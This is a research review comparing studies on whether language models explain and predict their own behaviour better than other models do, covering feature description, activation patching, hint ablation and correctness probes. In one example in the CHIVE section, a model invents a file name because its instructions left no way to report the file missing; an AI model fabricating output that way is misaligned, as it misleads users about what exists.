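Three recent studies trained models to explain themselves and compared them with other models trained to explain them, and their results conflict. A team from MIT and Transluce, an AI research organisation, found that models explain themselves better than other models do. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage, and Zeng and colleagues found one for some pairs of models but not others. All three studies compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, two open models of about the same size, so the choice of models can't fully explain the conflict.

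### Describing features inside a network

The Transluce team first released its results in November 2025, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. One task in the paper was to describe features, which are directions in a network's activations that respond to a particular kind of text. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names".

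The target was Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers had already extracted features from it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature had a machine-written description. The team inserted the feature into the explainer's input in place of a word and trained the explainer to write the description.

Other models organise their activations differently, so Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B also learned an adapter that converts the target's activations into a form the explainer can use.

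The team tested the explainers on features absent from training and on raw activations from ordinary text, which none of them had trained on. For the features, another model judged how closely each new description matched the existing one. For the raw activations, the score was 100 times the correlation between the real activity and the activity the description implied.

| Explainer | Held-out features | Raw activations |
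|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, adapter trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, adapter started at random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The nearest-neighbour baseline copies the description of the training feature with the most similar direction, so its score shows how well an explainer could do by memorising the training examples. The trained target beat this baseline by about 18 points on held-out features and 11 on raw activations, so it had learned to do more than memorise.

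### Similarity instead of identity

The target also beat Qwen and the 70B model, but it did no better than its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture, very similar training and nearly the same activations. Song and colleagues recommend comparing near-identical models like these, and this comparison provides no evidence that being the target helped by itself.

When the team also tested Gemma-2-9B as the target, it scored 43.5 on its own features and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, so the target again seemed to have an advantage. But the version of Gemma that Google had trained to follow instructions scored 57.1. It was similar enough to the target to interpret its features, and its extra training seems to have made it better at describing them.

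The results for the 70B model suggest that outside explainers did badly partly because they could not read their input. With a randomly initialized adapter, the 70B model scored 63.9 on held-out features. The team then pretrained an adapter to make the target's activations resemble those that the 70B model produced on the same text. Starting from this adapter raised the score to 74.1, closing more than 80% of the gap to the target. On raw activations, the same adapter closed a little over half of the gap.

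The nearest-neighbour baseline also suggests that Qwen's adapter worked poorly on raw activations, where the baseline scored 38.9 and Qwen scored 21.1. The baseline can't interpret text, but it needs no adapter because it compares directions in the target's own activations. Qwen's adapter had been trained on features. The target's lead of almost 29 points over Qwen is therefore weak evidence that Qwen lacked information only the target could have.

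The target's lead on held-out features was also largest when the explainers had little training data. With 0.8% of the features, Llama scored about 54 points (71% of its final score) and Qwen scored about 25 (35% of its final score). With all the data, Llama scored 76 and Qwen scored 70. One would expect this if Qwen first had to learn how to read another model's activations.

The Transluce team agrees that similarity between activations predicts how well an explainer does, but still describes the results as evidence of privileged access. The disagreement is partly about what "privileged access" means. The target can use its own activations without translation, which makes training much more efficient. But under the stricter definition, the target has privileged access only if an outsider with the same evidence can't match it, and Llama-3-8B did match it.

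### Predicting the effects of a change

The team's other two tasks asked explainers to predict what would happen if researchers changed something.

In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see whether they affect the answer. For example, they run the target on "Paris is the capital of", which it completes with "France". They then replace some of the activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and check whether the answer becomes "Italy". The explainer receives the text, the copied activations and where the researchers inserted them. It predicts whether the answer will change and what it will be.

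Input ablation removes part of the prompt instead. The team added hints such as "The answer is B" to MMLU questions. The explainer received the question with its hint and predicted whether the target's answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be.

For both tasks, the team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's results as well as on their own. The table shows how often explainers got both parts of the prediction right.

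| Explainer | Patching, Qwen as target | Patching, Llama as target | Hints, Qwen as target | Hints, Llama as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 41.7% | 83.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 48.6% | 58.1% | 63.8% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could. Adding the two models' scores for predicting themselves and subtracting their scores for predicting each other gives 64.0 + 48.6 − 54.1 − 41.7 = 16.8 points for patching and 83.4 + 63.8 − 58.1 − 56.7 = 32.4 points for hints. Both differences are much larger than the sampling error, and neither model's general strength can explain them.

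Being able to read the copied activations explains little of a model's advantage at predicting its own patching results. Qwen trained without those activations still predicted 59.9% of its own results, more than Llama predicted of Qwen's results with them. Similarly, Llama predicted 45.2% of its own results without the activations, while Qwen predicted 41.7% of Llama's with them.

A simpler explanation is that each explainer could predict the target's answer by answering the question itself. To be right about a hint, the explainer had to predict how the target would answer without it. Qwen's own answer would usually match the target's because the target was the original Qwen, while Llama's would match less often. Binder and colleagues proposed this self-simulation, which would also give an advantage to other models similar to the target.

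The explainer's prompt also did not include the target's answer to the hinted question, so the outside model lacked evidence that would have been easy to provide. If the hint was B and the target answered C, the target had evidently ignored the hint, and removing it would probably not change the answer. The target could work this out by simulating its own answer, but another model would have to guess.

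The hints may have increased the contrast. The team wanted hints that changed the target's answer about half the time, so it used different wording for each target. Qwen's hint was "The answer is B", while Llama's was "The answer to the previous, unrelated question was B". Hints apparently changed Llama's answers more easily. If Llama predicted Qwen's answers based on how it would answer itself, it would probably overestimate how often the hint worked. Qwen, predicting Llama's answers the same way, would underestimate it.

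Only part of the advantage came from predicting the content of the answer. The team separately scored whether explainers could tell if the answer would change, using F1, a measure that balances missed changes against false alarms. In the hint task, with Qwen as the target, Qwen scored 87.0 and Llama 70.5. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 74.2 and Qwen 71.3. The contrast fell from 32.4 to 19.4 points, and most of the remaining contrast came from Qwen.

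*Introspective Coupling*, a later paper from some of the same researchers, gives further evidence that models draw on their own behaviour when they answer such questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain its original behaviour while penalising changes to that behaviour, but the behaviour still changed slightly. On hint questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time, although its training examples described the old one. Training on explanations of a model from another family that behaved similarly often had the same effect.

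This suggests that the model learned how to report on itself from the training examples, rather than just memorising them. But without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The Transluce team trained its explainers without one, so the finding may not apply to them.

### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Hints are a narrow test because researchers know in advance both the likely cause and the behaviour it might change. Karvonen and colleagues built a four-step system called CHIVE to find causes that nobody had planted.

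1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots. It answers each one 30 times.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It writes a yes/no question that can identify the behaviour in any single response.
3. An agent forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target answers again, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
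4. A judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a model asked for a lighthearted comedy wrote a story of psychological decline. The prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed this to "I love being accepted", the model wrote a comedy. In another case, a model invented a file name because its instructions to respond with "NO other text" left it no way to report that the file was missing.

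The researchers turned these experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because the agent had selected each edit as worth testing.

They then trained models to judge these claims about themselves. Each example contained the original conversation, the target's response and a claim. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model that also conducted the investigations of itself.

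Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including ones from simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. But they only roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations and had no training on either target. Their AUC was within 0.03 of Opus's on every set of new investigations.

The training also improved predictions about hints, although it had not targeted them. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, so it was right about half the time. After training, it was right about 87% of the time when the hint was a user's opinion on a moral dispute and 65% of the time on MMLU questions. Opus was right about 78% and 83% of the time, respectively.

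To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. Each model received 23,944 examples. On about 1,500 new claims about Qwen and 1,400 about Llama, the model trained on claims about itself did no better than the other model given the same training.

A test of this size could have missed a small advantage, but not one as large as the Transluce team found on hints. Changes in the target's behaviour during training don't seem to explain the result either. When the researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, it was no better at predicting the effects of edits.

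The choice of test claims may have made privileged access harder to find. Karvonen and colleagues removed behaviours that changed for no apparent reason, such as a story's main character becoming Anna instead of Sarah after a trivial edit. This makes sense for testing whether explanations are useful, but an outside observer has little chance of predicting such changes, so a model might benefit most from information about itself in these cases. The researchers also describe most of the remaining behaviours as fairly simple, such as coding mistakes.

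It is also unclear whether either model learned anything specific to its target. Opus did about as well without training on the targets, so the smaller models may mainly have learned to judge which edits matter to language models in general. Swapping targets among the four trained models could test this.

### Nine kinds of question

Zeng and colleagues tested a wider range of questions about a model's own behaviour. Their benchmark's nine tasks draw on maths problems, coding exercises, safety tests and questions about social bias. The models predict whether an edit would change their answer, how likely they are to answer correctly, or how often their code would use a certain function. They also predict a whole response and write an edit that would change their answer.

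The researchers measure skill as the improvement over their dummy predictor. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 out of a maximum of 1.

They then trained three open models with reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate predictions. Training on all the tasks together raised average skill from −0.007 to 0.092 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.108 to 0.120 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.080 to 0.127 for GPT-OSS-20B. Much of the improvement for Llama and GPT-OSS came from giving answers in the required format. They estimate that better predictions accounted for 45% of Llama's improvement in raw score, 38% of GPT-OSS's and 88% of Qwen's.

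Even the trained models showed little skill on most of the tasks. Their averages depend heavily on two tasks, predicting a whole response and proposing an edit, on which the dummy predictor automatically scores zero. On the other seven tasks, all three models had an average skill very close to zero.

The comparison between models used explainers trained to estimate how likely an edit was to change the target's answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. But with Qwen and GPT-OSS, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did.

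| Explainer | Skill with Qwen3-8B as target | Skill with GPT-OSS-20B as target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.085 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.067 | 0.125 |

The contrast is 0.129 + 0.125 − 0.067 − 0.085 = 0.102, which is large compared with the scores. Zeng and colleagues still conclude that general capability matters at least as much as identity.

The results for Llama and Qwen fit that conclusion but don't rule out privileged access. The researchers point out that Llama started with much less skill than Qwen. The two-way contrast could be positive even though Qwen did better on both targets.

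### Possible reasons for the conflict

The choice of models matters to some extent, since Zeng and colleagues found different patterns for different pairs of models. But the Transluce team and Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair and still disagreed.

Access to activations doesn't explain the disagreement either. The Transluce team gave explainers activations in the feature and patching tasks, but found its largest contrast in the hint task, where the explainers saw only text.

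Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the amount of data might matter. They think a model has to learn the target's general habits from the examples before it can learn to use private information. Hint questions are all alike, so a model could learn those habits quickly. CHIVE covers thousands of different behaviours, for which 24,000 examples may be too few.

An advantage on CHIVE might appear only after a great deal of training, but there is some evidence against this. In the feature task, the target's lead over Qwen was largest with the least data and shrank as the data increased. Describing features is a different skill from predicting behaviour, though, so CHIVE may not follow the same pattern.

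The difference between short answers and open-ended behaviour seems more important. A model can compute which letter it would choose on a multiple-choice question in a single step. Predicting how often 30 long responses would contain a certain mistake, without writing anything, is much harder. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted the first word of their response much better than later ones, which fits this explanation. But short answers don't guarantee an advantage. Binder and colleagues found none when they asked about hints, which Karvonen and colleagues mention as a sign that such advantages may be fragile.

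The information given to the outside model may matter just as much. Both explainers read the target's response in CHIVE, but neither did in the Transluce team's hint task, so there the target could reconstruct its own answer while the outside model had to guess it. This difference could give the target an advantage in the hint task and none in CHIVE, even if the models had the same abilities in both tests.

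### A comparison that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers could train Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same identically worded hint questions and vary whether the explainer sees the target's hinted answer. If the self-advantage disappeared when the outsider could see that answer, the original result would mostly reflect missing evidence. If the advantage remained, researchers could then ask the same yes/no question about open-ended responses, using the same number of examples. If it vanished there, that would suggest that the difficulty lies in simulating long responses. Repeating both tests with more data would show whether the advantage returned, as Karvonen and colleagues' suggestion implies.

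The experiment should also include a close relative of one target, such as the instruction-trained Llama-3-8B explaining the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B. The Transluce team included close relatives only in the feature task, where Llama-3-8B did about as well as the target. If a close relative matched the target in the hint task too, similarity would be enough to explain the target's advantage. If the target clearly beat both its relative and Qwen after all three had trained on the same record, that would be much stronger evidence of privileged access than any of the three studies provides.

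## Do predictors of correct answers know the model or the question?

A system that can detect when a language model is likely to be wrong can look up more information or pass the question to a person. In correctness prediction, a probe or a second model estimates the chance that the target's answer is right. The estimate can be made before the target answers, using the question or the target's activations, or afterwards, when the predictor can also use the answer.

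A predictor that is given the answer can check it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect when a response isn't supported by its source text. The probes use the activations of a separate observer model that reads the response, and they reach an AUC of 0.894 without access to the activations of the model that wrote it. A predictor that runs before there is an answer has to rely on the question or on information about the target.

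AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Always predicting success also gives 0.5, even though it is 78% accurate when the target is right 78% of the time.

### An early test with two models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. Each model answered each trivia question 30 times, and the researchers trained it to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. Their largest model reached an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions.

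In a footnote, they warn that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer. They tested this on two models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. After training each model to predict its own success, they looked at the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
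|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher estimates for the questions that only it got right, so the predictions contained something specific to each model. If they had reflected only general difficulty, both models should have given higher estimates to the same group of questions. But the differences were only 5 to 7 points, and each model still put its average chance of success on the questions that only it got right below 50%.

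This doesn't show privileged access, because each model had trained on its own record and might have learned its strengths from it. Kadavath and colleagues therefore ran an explainer swap, training both models on both records. A and B predicted A's success equally well, with an AUC of 0.863. On B's success, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. The two-way contrast is 0.026, all of it from predictions of B's success. An outsider with the same record could therefore predict almost as well as the target.

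### Clues in the question

Seo and colleagues studied how much of this kind of success comes from what they call question-side shortcuts, features of a question that predict whether the answer will be marked right without revealing anything about the target. Besides the question's format and subject, they found shortcuts created by faulty answer keys. For example, one question in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. The only answer marked right is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that answers about people's fields of work are often marked wrong. Questions such as "How old is Barack Obama?" create another shortcut, because language models are often wrong about facts that change over time.

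Researchers can't easily find and remove every shortcut, so Seo and colleagues estimate the shortcuts' total effect. They use sBERT, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers summarising its meaning, to summarise each question. They then train a classifier to predict from these summaries whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. sBERT is far too small to store many facts, so they assume that its summaries describe only the question. They subtract the classifier's AUC from that of a probe on Llama's own activations, and treat the remainder as self-awareness.

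| Dataset | AUC from the question | AUC from Llama's activations | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, unfamiliar subjects | 0.575 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, restricted question types and unfamiliar subjects | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, unfamiliar subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

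On ParaRel, the classifier achieved 84% of the probe's advantage over guessing without any access to Llama's activations. On Mintaka, another set of factual questions, and Explain, which asks for longer answers, it achieved about 60%. (The paper gives a remainder of 0.085 for Mintaka, but its own AUCs imply 0.104.)

The remainder may overstate self-awareness. sBERT may be unable to distinguish an obscure singer from a famous one. If Llama's activations show that the singer is obscure, this counts towards Llama's self-awareness, even though most large language models could have supplied the same information. The remainder may also understate self-awareness, because the sBERT classifier was trained on Llama's record and could have learned which subjects Llama is unusually weak in.

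The remainder on ParaRel doubled when the test questions came from unfamiliar subjects. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more information about the model when shortcuts are less useful. But AUCs aren't additive, and when the question already predicts success well, even useful information about the model may raise the score only slightly.

Llama's confidence predicted correct answers better than the probe did on unfamiliar subjects. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities it gave to its most likely first words. The AUC was 0.692 on the original ParaRel test and 0.731 on unfamiliar subjects, where the probe's AUC fell to 0.703. These probabilities can carry little information about a question's subject, so a predictor based on them can't use the subject as a shortcut as easily.

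Researchers can remove a known shortcut from a model's activations before training a probe on them. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests, so the study subtracts the part of each activation that is a linear function of length. This doesn't remove shortcuts that the researchers haven't thought of.

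Another approach is to test a probe on a different dataset, where the old shortcuts may not work. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) found that probes on Gemma-3-4B averaged close to chance when moved to a different kind of task. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome, while probes on Gemma and Qwen models lost all of theirs. Failure to transfer suggests that a probe has learned something about the dataset. But a probe that transfers hasn't necessarily learned about the target model, since it could be relying on general signs of difficulty.

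### Predictions by other models

A better way to account for difficulty is to use another large model as the predictor. Xiao and colleagues compared Llama3-70B with Qwen2.5-72B and found that they predicted Llama's success about equally well from the questions alone.

When both models could also read Llama's answers, Qwen judged those answers better than Llama did. After the same training, Qwen's judgments were right 84.4% of the time and Llama's 80.7%, with AUCs of 0.875 and 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of the exam questions correctly, about five points more than Llama. General ability mattered even more among smaller models without this training. Gemma3-4B had an AUC of 0.587 when judging itself, while Qwen3-8B had 0.822 when judging Gemma. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for each of the five models tested, including itself.

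Removing the answers makes greater knowledge less useful. The AUCs for this version show some skill that the earlier accuracy figures did not:

| Predictor | Llama3-70B as target | Qwen2.5-72B as target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 |

Qwen predicted both targets slightly better, so Llama had no advantage at predicting itself in the direct comparison. However, the two-way contrast is 0.747 + 0.763 − 0.753 − 0.732 = 0.025, almost the same as in Kadavath's experiment. The same calculation gives 0.018 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and 0.010 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. With about 3,500 test questions, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so none of these contrasts is convincing on its own. They are consistent with no self-advantage or a very small one.

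Xiao and colleagues then trained a single Qwen3-8B predictor on the questions, answers and results of eight models. They tested it on two models left out of its training data and compared it with specialists trained on those two models' records. On Phi-3-mini, the general predictor was right 80.0% of the time and the specialist 78.7%. On Qwen3-32B, the figures were 87.1% and 87.3%.

The general predictor had an advantage because it trained on eight records, while each specialist trained on one. Even so, a predictor with no record of the particular model should have done much worse if judging answers depended mainly on knowing that model. Researchers also train predictors called assessors to forecast new models' results from the question alone.

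Including the target model's name helped the predictor a little. Xiao and colleagues trained two versions of the general predictor on the question and the chosen letter, without the rest of the response, and gave only one of them the target's name. That version had an accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 76.3% for the other, but the AUCs were closer, at 0.852 and 0.847.

### Confidence shared by 20 models

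A model can also predict its own success by saying whether it can answer a question. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models to do this on six benchmarks, including ones on trivia, law and mathematics. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They compared the models in pairs. If one model predicts that it can answer a question and another predicts that it can't, the first should be more likely to get it right. They measured this with a correlation that is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if the more confident model always does better. The average correlation was only 0.037 on trivia and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. On most benchmarks, even this weak relationship disappeared when they compared models of similar accuracy.

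The exception was another mathematics benchmark, where the correlation was 0.072. Many of the reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could. Their confidence was informative because they had already tried, so Moran and Whiting don't count it as the self-knowledge they were looking for.

Other models' confidence often predicted the target's success better than the target's own. For seven representative combinations of model and benchmark, Moran and Whiting asked the model the confidence question 20 times and compared its answers with the average confidence of all the models. The average was the better predictor in six combinations and practically equal in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on trivia, the AUC was 0.750 using the average and 0.622 using Haiku's own confidence.

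This comparison favours the average, because combining many models cancels some of their errors. A model could have some information about itself and still predict less accurately than the average. The pairwise test is stronger evidence, since it checks only whether differences in confidence match differences in performance.

Even the models' shared sense of difficulty was unreliable on questions that divided the models. On trivia, its correlation with the questions' actual difficulty was 0.59, but it fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting left out questions on which nearly all the models succeeded or failed, or nearly all gave the same confidence judgement.

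### Probes on the target and its peers

A model's statements of confidence might miss information in its activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) looked for this information by changing which model's activations a probe could read.

For each of three targets, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers trained three kinds of probe to predict from the question whether the target would answer correctly. A self-probe uses the target's activations, a peer probe uses those of another model given the same question, and a third probe uses the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns text into numbers as sBERT does but is much larger. All the probes are trained on the target's results, so this is an explainer swap that uses activations.

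The peer probes improve on Seo's baseline because a peer of similar size probably also encodes which people and events are obscure. If the self-probe still does better, the target's activations may contain information that the peer's do not.

The researchers used three factual datasets, Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and two mathematical ones, MATH and GSM1K. They took activations from the last token of the question at every fifth layer and averaged the AUCs across layers. They later added the larger Qwen-3-32B as both a target and a peer.

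On the full test sets, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. With Qwen-3-32B included, Gemma's self-probe beat the best peer probe by about 0.02 on the factual questions, but the other three models' self-probes only matched the best peer probes or did slightly worse. Gemma's activations also predicted other models' success especially well, which suggests that they represent the questions better in general. On mathematics, peer and embedding probes did about as well as self-probes.

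Ashuach and colleagues argue that agreement between models could hide privileged information. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If a probe can predict from a peer's activations whether the peer will answer correctly, the same prediction will usually be right for the target. The target's own activations might contain better information about the target, but it wouldn't change the prediction on most questions. There may also be little privileged information to find, since Blandfort and Pawar estimated a target-specific share of only about 0.04 for accuracy across exam subjects.

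### Questions on which the models disagree

To remove the effect of agreement, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model answered correctly and the other incorrectly. They still trained the probes on all kinds of questions.

This can remove the benefit of knowing how hard a question is. In the earlier example of item difficulty, the stronger model had a 73% chance on the easier question and 27% on the harder one, and the weaker model had 50% and 12%. If their answers are independent, the chances of a disagreement are:

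| | Only the stronger model is right | Only the weaker model is right | Stronger model's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier question | 0.73 × 0.50 = 36.5% | 0.27 × 0.50 = 13.5% | 73% |
| Harder question | 0.27 × 0.88 = 23.8% | 0.73 × 0.12 = 8.8% | 73% |

When the models disagree, the question's difficulty doesn't help predict which one is right, so a predictor that used only difficulty would have an AUC of 0.5 on these questions. Real models don't follow this formula exactly, but it shows why scores should fall sharply on the disagreement subset.

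The next table gives the AUC of the self-probe minus that of the best peer probe, with Qwen-3-32B included.

| Target | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagreements | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | +0.032 | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
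| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 | 0.000 | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 |

Eleven of the 12 gaps on disagreements are positive, and nine are statistically significant. On MATH, by contrast, the self-probes scored 0.004 to 0.011 below the best peer probes. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of whether they will answer factual questions correctly, but not mathematical ones.

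The results for individual layers fit this explanation. On factual questions, the gap was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the network. Other research suggests that models retrieve facts in the middle layers, so the self-probe may be detecting whether the target has retrieved the relevant fact. On mathematical questions, the self-probe had no consistent advantage at any depth.

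But the self-probes' AUCs were low on these questions. The paper also reports each gap as a percentage of the distance between the peer's AUC and a perfect score. For Llama on Mintaka, a gap of 0.032 is 6.4% of that distance, so the peer's AUC must have been about 0.50 and the self-probe's about 0.53. The same calculation puts the self-probes' AUCs between about 0.49 and 0.57 on factual disagreements, compared with about 0.75 for Gemma on the full test sets. Using the best layer instead of the average raises the range to about 0.53 to 0.61. So the activations probably contain some information about which model will be right, but the probes can't predict well from it.

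Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of the ordinary signal comes from the things a question mentions. They reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained probes on the target's activations for this shortened text. On the factual datasets, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing. They may detect which people and places the target has learned particularly well, or which ones are generally famous. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it used only the target's activations.

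### The problem with selecting disagreements

The disagreement subset creates its own problem because the researchers choose its questions based on the results. On these questions, the target is right exactly when the peer is wrong. If a peer probe has learned to use signs that the peer will answer correctly, those signs push it towards the wrong prediction about the target.

A probe that perfectly detected the peer's success would behave like the predictor in the earlier example that memorised B's answers. That predictor was right about A on all 80 shared answers and none of the 20 differing ones. A coin flip would be right on only about 50 of the 100 answers, but that would include about 10 of the 20 differing ones.

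A self-probe can therefore have an advantage on the disagreement subset without using any information about the target, which may explain some of the gaps. For Gemma on HotpotQA, the reported figures imply an AUC of about 0.50 for the average self-probe and about 0.48 for the best peer probe. The self-probe was no better than guessing, and the gap arose because the peer probe was worse.

Both models in a pair can show a gap even when only one has privileged knowledge. Suppose A's activations show whether A knows the answer, while B's show only how hard the question is. When A is the target, its self-probe has a real advantage. When B is the target, its self-probe performs only at chance. It still beats the probe on A's activations, which scores below chance because it relies on what A knows rather than what B knows.

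Ashuach and colleagues accounted for this reversal by training the probes on the full set. A peer probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to predict the opposite of the peer's result. Training on the full set prevents this, but the peer probe then learns a relationship that is reversed in the test.

They discuss a related objection in an appendix. Questions on which models disagree may be harder or otherwise unusual, and this might favour self-probes. They reply that greater difficulty should weaken both kinds of probe by a similar amount, whereas the peer probes got worse by more than the self-probes. This reasonably answers the concern about difficulty but not the one about selection, because we should expect the same result if the peer's own knowledge misleads the peer probe.

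The mathematics results are a better defence. The researchers selected the MATH questions in the same way, and had between 2,500 and 3,000 disagreements for each pair of the three original models. If selection always favoured the self-probe, the self-probe should have had an advantage on MATH too, but it had no consistent advantage. The same was true on GSM1K, though those results are less informative because each pair disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

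However, selection can bias a peer probe only if the peer's activations contain information about the peer's own success. They may contain it for factual questions but not for mathematical ones. By the time a model has read the question, it may already have retrieved a fact, but it usually hasn't worked through a mathematical problem. So finding no gap in mathematics doesn't rule out a bias on factual questions.

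The gaps are still evidence that at least some models' activations reveal more about their own model's factual knowledge than other models' activations do. If none did, we would expect neither a real advantage nor this bias. The gaps don't show which models these are, or how much the extra information would improve predictions on ordinary questions.

### Tests that keep all the questions

Researchers could avoid the selection problem by training one probe on the peer's activations and another on the peer's and target's activations together, then comparing the two on all the test questions. If the combined probe did better, the target's activations would contain useful information that the first probe couldn't get from the peer. Ashuach and colleagues compare self-probes with peer probes but don't report this combination.

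The test would need a control, because the target's activations might help only by providing a second estimate of the question's difficulty. Researchers could check this by adding a second peer's activations instead of the target's. If the target's activations helped more than those of any similar peer, that would be better evidence that they contain information specific to the target. The improvement would probably be small, since the models agree on most questions, so the test would need thousands of questions.

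Researchers could also group the questions only by whether the peer answered correctly. Within each group, they could test whether the self-probe or the peer probe better separates the target's successes from its failures. Because the peer's result would be the same throughout each group, detecting it would neither help nor hurt a probe's performance.

Some studies have tested whether activations add to other information, though not to a peer's activations. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added the model's activations to information from its output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, partly because there was little room for improvement (for Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.983). All four gains were statistically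 significant, but a peer that read the same questions might have provided some of the same information.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) included features of the question in its baseline and found that adding activations from the first 48 tokens of a response raised the AUC by about 0.05. It then compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, which held difficulty constant. Across 237 such pairs, a probe on the activations identified the right attempt 71% of the time, while a simple classifier using only the words in those 48 tokens did so 76% of the time. The probe detected a sign of success beyond the question's difficulty, but an outside observer could have found it by reading the text.

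## Do explainers that read activations describe the model or its input?

So far, explainers that read activations seem to describe mostly the target's input. They can also extract some information that exists only in the target's weights, the numbers a model learns during training. It is hard to tell which of these an explanation reflects, because a verbalizer, which turns activations into text, can reconstruct the input from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge, which will often match the target's.

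### Random labels for probes

An earlier version of this problem arose with probes. A probe that names each word's part of speech may succeed because the network has worked out the grammar of the sentence, or because the probe has memorised which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The gap between the probe's two scores is its selectivity:

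selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

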